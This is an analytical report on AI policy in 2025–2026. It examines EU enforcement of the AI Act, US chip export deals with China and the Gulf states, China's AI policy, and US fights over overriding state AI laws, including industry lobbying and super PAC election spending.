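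Campaigners want the EU to go further. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". Uuk reports that three other organisations and Stuart Russell asked EU leaders in November to give officials the means to check developers' claims about their models. At present, the strictest duties rely heavily on what developers declare.

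### Standards, tariffs or investment

In their July 2025 letter, the companies asked the Commission to pause both the rules for high-risk uses and the rules for the most powerful models. They eventually got a delay only for high-risk uses. Because they made both requests to the same Commission at the same time, the different outcomes are unusually useful for comparing the possible reasons for the delay.

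Late standards explain this difference well. The code of practice for general-purpose models was published on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began, whereas the standards for high-risk uses were unfinished. Virkkunen had also given this reason before the companies made their request. Companies may still have influenced the standards' progress. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominate the work because they can pay for staff and consultants to attend. But nobody has shown that they deliberately slowed the work, which would be the procedural obstruction that one of Wei and colleagues' experts described.

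Fear of American tariffs explains the pattern poorly. Most companies that build the most powerful models are American, so a Commission that wanted to please Trump would have delayed their duties first. The US mission to the EU objected to the draft code in April 2025, and the Commission published a final version anyway. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The AI Office still started using its new powers the following month.

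The American pressure was nevertheless real. In November 2025, five days after the omnibus proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Washington would help resolve a dispute over steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. The offer came too late to have prompted the proposal, and it concerned trade rather than investment, but it may have made governments keener to pass the omnibus. Any formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be a stronger test of whether the Commission fears tariffs, because a penalty would fall directly on American companies.

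Concern about investment better fits the delay of the high-risk rules. Those rules affect thousands of European firms that make or use AI, including some that had pledged money in Paris nine months before the Commission proposed the delay. Officials repeatedly spoke of competitiveness and compliance costs. However, no known pledge depended on a delay, and despite the pledges, the Commission did not spare Mistral, one of the companies asking for relief, the duties for general-purpose models.

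The EU and Britain both announced large AI investments in 2025 and heard the same complaints from Washington, but the EU kept binding duties for frontier models while Britain never introduced them. One reason is that the EU had already passed its law, and suspending the frontier duties would have required the Commission, Parliament and most national governments to agree on a new law within months. Slow lawmaking, which usually helps companies that want to avoid regulation, also helped keep these rules in place.

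The EU also risks less by regulating frontier developers, since nearly all of them are based elsewhere and must follow the Act to sell their models in Europe. France's defence of an 18-person start-up in 2023 suggests that European governments might be less strict if more of these developers were European.

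## Chip exports to China and the Gulf states

In most of these cases, rivalry with China and the wish for investment both push a government to leave AI companies alone. The two motives conflict over chip exports. A US government that cared most about staying ahead of China would stop American companies from selling advanced AI chips there, while one that put business first would allow the sales.

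Trump's administration blocked sales of one of Nvidia's chips to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December allowed sales of a much more powerful chip in return for 25% of the proceeds. It also approved chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) after both had promised very large investments in the United States.

### Why the United States controls chips

Developers train and run frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. China struggles to make its own, partly because the US and its allies also restrict exports of chipmaking machines. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate, former National Security Council official Feith (2026) says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those from Huawei, its main Chinese rival. He cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only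 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the US in 2026.

Joe Biden's administration introduced controls on chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. It aimed to keep China from using the chips to modernise its military, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Extinction risk was not the stated reason. But chips are one of the few parts of AI development that officials can count and stop at a border, so a government that wanted to slow frontier AI would probably start with them.

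### The H20 ban and the 15% deal

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just within Biden's limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

Nvidia's access to Trump and its large pledge to manufacture in the US did not prevent the ban on exporting its H20 chip to China. In April Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club that cost $1 million a head, and NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. On 14 April Nvidia said that it and its partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the US over four years, and the next day it disclosed the ban.

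Huang met Trump again in July, and within days Nvidia said the government would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the sales to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers needed and China had begun to restrict in April. The need for magnets may therefore have influenced the decision as much as Huang did.

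The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) objected that month. It argued that Nvidia could make H20s on a scale no Chinese company could match, so a ban would not simply send Nvidia's customers to Huawei. It cited an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025.

In August Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its H20 revenue from China and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15%. AMD, another US chip designer, accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trade lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It was also hard to defend on security grounds, since a payment to the Treasury would not reduce any danger the H20 posed.

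The deal raised almost nothing. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the quarter that ended in October 2025. A 15% share of that is $7.5 million.

### The H200 and the 25% share

On 8 December 2025 Trump wrote on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing power, to approved Chinese customers. The US would receive a 25% cut of the sales. Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025) quotes his claim that the policy would "support American Jobs" and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had responded "positively!"

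This time the administration collected its share through an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the US for testing before they go to China. The tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains. Chinese officials worried that, because of the detour through the US, the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities by the time they arrived.

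The formal rule followed in January. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. An exporter must meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received.
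- The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips, including those who connect remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Kessler said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Neither document gives the 25% share or any investment pledge as a reason.

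#### What reached China

Hardly any H200s reached China for months. Nvidia had sold none there by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the US had approved ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, they held back after guidance from their own government. In July Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", as The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

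China began to allow limited deliveries that summer under its own import licences, but required most of the chips that ByteDance and Tencent could buy to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

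On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of H200-family chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. The company gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang, the most vocal advocate of the sales, had resigned five days earlier over his personal conduct.

The stockpile and the sales figure are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had earned $2.4 billion from 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, yet a server with eight of them sold for about $300,000 in China a year earlier. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the sources may have overstated how many there were.

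Either way, the money was small for both Nvidia and the US government. The $2.4 billion in sales was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, which was $115.8 billion according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). A 25% cut of all those sales would have been $600 million, roughly 0.01% of what the federal government takes in each year. Trump may still have valued being able to announce a payment.

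Nvidia's less powerful products may be worth more. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million graphics cards that comply with the export limits, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang had exceptional access to Trump. He travelled with Trump to Beijing for a summit in May 2026, and the January rule followed months of his lobbying, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Huang said the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion and argued that shutting American companies out of it would help their Chinese competitors.

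There is a serious strategic case for his argument. Most AI programmers write code for Nvidia's software, and moving it to another company's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia, Huawei earns less and has fewer people improving its software. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, some US officials came to believe that selling the H200 while holding back newer chips could slow China's move to its own chips.

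Feith replies that China built world-leading industries in solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls. China's wish for self-reliance came before the chip controls and would outlast them. In his view, selling chips to China would subsidise Chinese AI companies, which could then compete with American ones in other countries.

Beijing's policy further weakens Huang's dependence argument, which assumes that Chinese companies can choose their own chips. China reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, to be used for training models, and wanted companies to favour domestic chips for running them. Chinese developers would get Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, but Huawei would keep much of the rest of the market, so China would depend on the US much less than the US had hoped.

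### Objections in Congress and new restrictions

Members of both parties opposed the sales. At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the H200 decision a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that a White House technology adviser defended the decision the same week. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), published by FDD, a think tank where Pottinger chairs the China programme, rejected Kessler's defence that few chips had been shipped.

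Senators had a package of bills to consider by June. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on chip exports into law and require officials to notify Congress before approving sensitive sales. Another bill would stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. Feith also wanted a law against smuggling, which by one estimate had supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

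In mid-November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the administration restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. Under its new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs permission before it uses newly restricted chips to give a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 760 H200s provide. Companies also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

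The bureau's announcement pointedly said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as evidence of a split inside the government. That same week Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and called him a friend, with the treasury secretary and the secretary of state beside him. Both men's departments had helped draft the curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump wanted a stable relationship with Xi, while some of his officials wanted to keep chips from China, so it makes little sense to speak of one American motive.

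### Gulf pledges and the end of the diffusion rule

A week before he left office, Biden issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could not. Countries in between faced a cap on their total computing power. This middle group included the UAE, India, Israel and Poland, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). One worry was that Chinese companies were already getting around the controls by using data centres abroad, including in the Middle East, as guests explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

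On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Trump landed in Saudi Arabia the same day. The older controls remained, so exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Dropping the rule removed a fixed ceiling on exports and left Washington free to bargain over each licence.

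| | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Promised investment in the US | $600bn over four years, later raised to almost $1tn | $1.4tn over ten years |
| First announced | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Main AI builder | Humain, a state-owned company | G42, an Abu Dhabi company with state backing |
| Licences announced in November 2025 | Chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | The same |

The pledges are very large relative to the countries' economies. Saudi Arabia's original figure comes to $150 billion a year, more than a tenth of its economy, and it also has expensive projects at home. The UAE's pledge is more than twice its annual output. Neither government is likely to spend the full amount on schedule.

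#### Did the licences depend on investment?

During Trump's visit to the UAE, the American and Emirati governments agreed on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with more than half the combined capacity of the first seven American Stargate sites. According to the White House, the UAE promised in return to build or finance data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

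Officials then seem to have enforced this condition. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick had held up chips for the UAE because he wanted its American investments settled first. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had issued the first licences after the UAE made plans to match the chips' value in investment. There is less public evidence of a similar condition for Saudi Arabia, although its pledge and its chips were also part of a wider deal.

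The officials involved were familiar with this kind of bargaining. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the administration had used its tariff powers "to spur hundreds of billions of dollars of new investment". His bureau runs the investigations behind those tariffs and also issues chip export licences.

The administration also made a strategic argument. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, said Huawei would sell to the Gulf if the US refused. But Reuters reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, and Kessler thought Huawei could make only 200,000 advanced chips for all its customers in 2025. Huawei could hardly have replaced Nvidia when the US made the deal, though it might have become a serious alternative later.

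The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the November licences. These reduce the chance that the chips or their computing power will go to China, but they don't address what the buyers might train. A campus of that size could eventually support frontier AI development.

#### Emirati money in Trump family businesses

People connected to the UAE's government were also putting money into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family partly owns and founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. In May 2025, two weeks before the president's visit, the company said that MGX, the Emirati partner in Stargate, would use World Liberty's digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty can invest the money behind those digital dollars and keep the return, which would be $80 million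 a year at 4% interest.

In September 2025, The New York Times investigated this deal and the chip agreement. It found people involved in both but no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded one for the other.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration, investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, and that $187 million of this went to Trump family entities. Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs both G42 and MGX, so he had an interest in American chip policy.

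The White House denied any conflict of interest and said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children. Trump said he had not known about the investment. World Liberty said it had nothing to do with chips.

Trump's family received the payments before he approved the chip deal, which is reason enough to investigate. But the payments don't show that he would have refused the deal without them. The UAE had also offered to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Saudi Arabia received the same allowance of chips in November. The comparison with Saudi Arabia is imperfect, though, because a Saudi-owned developer pays to use Trump's name on its buildings.

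Private gain is a different explanation from Russell's. Any president would face pressure to secure data centres and jobs, but a payment to one president's family could influence only him.

### China's own policy

Lindblom's argument depends on private companies deciding where to invest. China has large private technology companies, but the state owns the biggest banks, runs investment funds and can tell companies which chips to buy. If private investors' leverage were the main reason governments let frontier AI continue, China should find it easier than the US to hold back.

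China's national "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government also supports Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic chipmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*.

China does regulate how companies use AI. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules do more to maintain political control and public order than to prevent extinction. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but both are still trying to build more powerful systems.

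Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports show that it can act against its own companies' commercial interests for strategic reasons. By October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese developers badly wanted the chips, but officials restricted them to reduce reliance on the US rather than to slow AI.

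China's example therefore counts against the idea that private investment is necessary for a government to back frontier AI. Rivalry and the hope of growth can be enough. Investment may still play a role there, because Chinese officials also need growth, and local governments compete for factories and data centres much as American states do.

### What decided the exports

The four tests give different answers for China and the Gulf.

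Nvidia promised $500 billion before it disclosed the H20 ban, so the promise plainly wasn't enough to secure a licence. The officials who later relaxed the rules spoke of jobs and of keeping Chinese developers on American technology. The 15% and 25% shares of sales were explicit prices for permission to sell, but they weren't investments and they raised very little. Trade diplomacy explains the timing at least as well, since the H20 reversal came during talks over rare earths and the H200 decision followed a meeting with Xi.

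Biden faced the same company and the same potential customers as Trump but tightened the controls, which suggests that the president's priorities mattered more than the size of the market. Trump also refused to let Nvidia sell China its newer Blackwell chips, although they would have earned the company more. Rivalry seems to have set an upper limit on what China could buy, and trade deals and Huang's lobbying could influence policy within that limit. The limit may change, since CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has talked of possible Blackwell sales in two or three years.

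The Gulf case is much stronger evidence of a bargain over investment. The pledges came before the decision, the White House publicised them, and the UAE's licences reportedly depended on matching investment. No other case so far has terms this direct. But the investors were foreign governments that needed something only the US could supply, so Washington had great leverage over them. It used chips to extract investment, rather than giving in to a company that might build elsewhere.

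None of these decisions involved a recorded judgment about extinction risk, but they weaken a common defence of accepting that risk, which is that China will build dangerous systems if the United States does not. The US government can influence how easily China builds them. Selling China an older chip could be consistent with the defence if it preserved the American lead, as some officials believed. Selling it for a share of the revenue suggests that the president had motives besides rivalry with China.

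## The fight over state AI laws and the industry's election spending

AI companies and their allies in Washington have tried since May 2025 to get the federal government to override state AI laws. By December 2026 Congress had not passed any of their proposals. President Trump issued an executive order instead, but an order cannot repeal a state law. Over the same period, industry investors and executives built one of the country's richest political networks, and people who favour stricter AI rules built another to oppose it.

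### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, promoted the idea. Under the Senate version, only states that held off regulating AI could get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company would comply with 50 sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Supporters of the ban argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow the industry and help China. Anthropic disagreed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

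Most Republican governors also opposed the ban, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. Parents whose children had died after online harms opposed it too. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and did not want to put internet grants at risk.

Cruz tried to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where the music industry wanted protection from AI copies of singers' voices. They agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and artists. Critics pointed out that even those laws could lose their exemption if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then backed out, saying the text could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk.

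She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed removing the ban altogether. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025, the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting to remove his own proposal. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the ban, opposed the whole bill.

The vote understates support for the ban. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily", and one prominent opponent admitted that it had seemed likely to survive just hours before the vote. Once Blackburn changed sides, the ban was going to fail, and its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. Republican leaders also had no votes to spare, since the Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, according to Inside Privacy. Still, hardly any senator wanted to be on record defending what the industry had asked for.

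Extinction risk played little part in the ban's defeat. The senators who stopped it talked mainly about children, artists and consumers.

### The second attempt and Trump's order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump supported them, writing on social media that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that state overregulation threatened this growth. State officials from both parties objected again, and in early December the leaders left pre-emption out of the bill.

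Also in November, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions.

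Those assumptions are very optimistic. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of GDP, so raising an extra $561 billion would require the economy to be nearly 1% larger on average over the decade. Acemoglu's forecast implies that AI as a whole will raise productivity by less than 1% by the end of a decade, so the trade group expects a larger gain from removing state laws than he expects from AI.

Trump signed his order on 11 December. According to the text in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it told officials to:

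- set up a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws;
- publish a list of "onerous" state laws;
- deny the states on that list some of the money left in a federal broadband programme, and consider attaching similar conditions to other grants;
- consider federal disclosure rules for AI models that would override state ones;
- draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

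The draft law was not to touch state rules on child safety, which had caused so much trouble in the Senate.

The order gives investment as a reason more openly than Trump's January 2025 orders did. It credits his earlier deregulation with "trillions of dollars of investments across the country", although much of that money has only been promised. It also says the US is in a race with adversaries, that 50 sets of rules are hard on start-ups, and that some states force AI models to adopt a political ideology.

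Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the group has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order. A president can order federal officials to sue, withhold grants or propose a bill, but state laws stay in force until a court or Congress overrides them.

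### States and courts in 2026

The White House had its clearest success in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill much like California's SB 53, with added protections for children who use chatbots. A House committee approved it unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary that June, with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

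In April, xAI sued over a Colorado law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law itself discriminated because it allowed AI systems that promote diversity (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026).

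A judge postponed enforcement of Colorado's AI law at the request of both sides, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). In May, before any court had ruled on the law, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one. The lawsuit may have helped bring about the change, but the governor already had a task force working on revisions.

Minnesota did not back down from its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. xAI sued in July to stop the ban, and the Justice Department supported the company in a court filing, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC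 v. Ellison*.

Neither lawsuit concerned catastrophic risk. The task force could still challenge California's or New York's frontier AI law, but by late November its work had not led to a court ruling on whether the federal government can override state AI laws without an act of Congress.

### Congress offers audits in exchange

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had dismissed fears of "evil robots", published a 269-page draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced audits twice a year. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Two hundred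 and three state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it too.

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers of very large models and would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this limit into a "floor", so that states could keep stricter rules. If a federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Companies would get less of what they want, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

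The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than on other subjects. Fiefia told a panel in December that states should keep control over child safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He opposes a freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

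### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies report their federal lobbying costs to Congress every quarter. The table gives figures for July to September 2026. Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), Apple's from *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News, 2026), and the rest from *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026).

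| Company | Federal lobbying, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9m |
| Apple | $3.1m |
| Nvidia | $2.15m |
| Anthropic | $2.11m |
| OpenAI | $1.53m |

The last three companies each set a record. A watchdog group put their combined spending at $7.5 million, compared with $5.79 million in the table. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the definition in lobbying law.

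OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of the year, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which draws on the Financial Times.

These are small sums for large companies. Meta spends about as much on property and equipment every half hour as it spent on lobbying in the whole quarter. Lobbying totals also don't show what a company wants. Anthropic, which has generally asked for more regulation, spent about 50% more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the lobbying was about other matters, including copyright, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity.

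### Super PACs for and against regulation

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate vote. It said it had more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants one light set of national AI rules. According to a Washington Post report in the NZ Herald, the group set out to sideline people who warn that AI could threaten human survival.

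Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake and its allies spent more than $130 million on congressional races, including over $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had been tough on crypto. Brown lost, and the next year Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. Politicians concluded that opposing crypto was dangerous, although Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by eleven.

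A second network, Public First, launched a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to the network on the condition that the money not go towards elections. Such a gift can still free up other donors' money for campaigns by covering a group's staff and research.

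| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Spent on the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz | Light national rules that replace state laws | At least $54m |
| Public First | Amodei and other safety advocates | Stricter AI rules | Over $63m |
| Fairshake | Crypto companies | Rules that favour crypto | $166m |

These totals come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. It also puts Elon Musk's election spending at more than $445 million, nearly four times the two AI networks' combined spending. Musk has many interests besides AI, so not all of his spending should be counted as AI money.

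In 2025 Meta founded its own committees for state elections, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state candidates friendly to the industry.

### The New York primary

Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, a wealthy part of Manhattan where the Democratic primary in June 2026 would effectively decide the winner. Bores wanted mandatory safety tests for frontier models and possibly a kill switch.

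His main opponent was Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman and to Governor Kathy Hochul, both of whom endorsed him. The figures below are from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

| Spender | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (part of Public First) | For Bores | Over $13m |
| You Can Push Back (funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto executive) | For Bores | $3.3m |
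| DREAM NYC (backed by AI workers and safety supporters) | For Bores | $2.5m |
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8m |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | At least $10m |

Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking Bores for working at Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, for taking donations from Palantir employees, and for receiving help from rival super PACs. The advertisements included little about AI safety. Fairshake had used the same approach in 2024, when its advertisements rarely mentioned crypto.

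Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. It is hard to credit Leading the Future with this result, because Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when the group entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national publicity and much of his outside money. Including Bloomberg's contribution, the two sides spent roughly equal amounts, so the race cannot show what would happen if one side had far more money.

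The industry also gained little from Lasher's victory. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself, according to *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, a Bloomberg column carried by The Star. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had shown such interest in the race.

After OpenAI employees complained about the campaign, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. OpenAI had welcomed the final version of the RAISE Act only six months before money from Brockman, its president, helped defeat the Act's sponsor. Executives' donations can therefore conflict with their company's official position.

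### The November midterms

In November 2026, at least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But most of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. White, whose newsletter tracks technology money in politics, calls this backing the winners. This practice builds goodwill with future lawmakers and makes the group look more powerful than it is.

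Crypto and AI super PACs did worse in close races. By White's (2026) count in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, the side they supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. Most of the money spent on the losing side came from crypto, including more than $64 million in Ohio, where Brown won back a Senate seat. The AI networks had largely avoided such contests. According to Sledge, they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

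Leading the Future and its allies did their largest general-election spending in South Carolina, where they spent $4–5 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). In Florida they spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and then publicly supported state AI laws.

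Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. But several Republicans it supported lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Many of the Republicans whom either network backed would have lost anyway, because Democrats won both houses of Congress.

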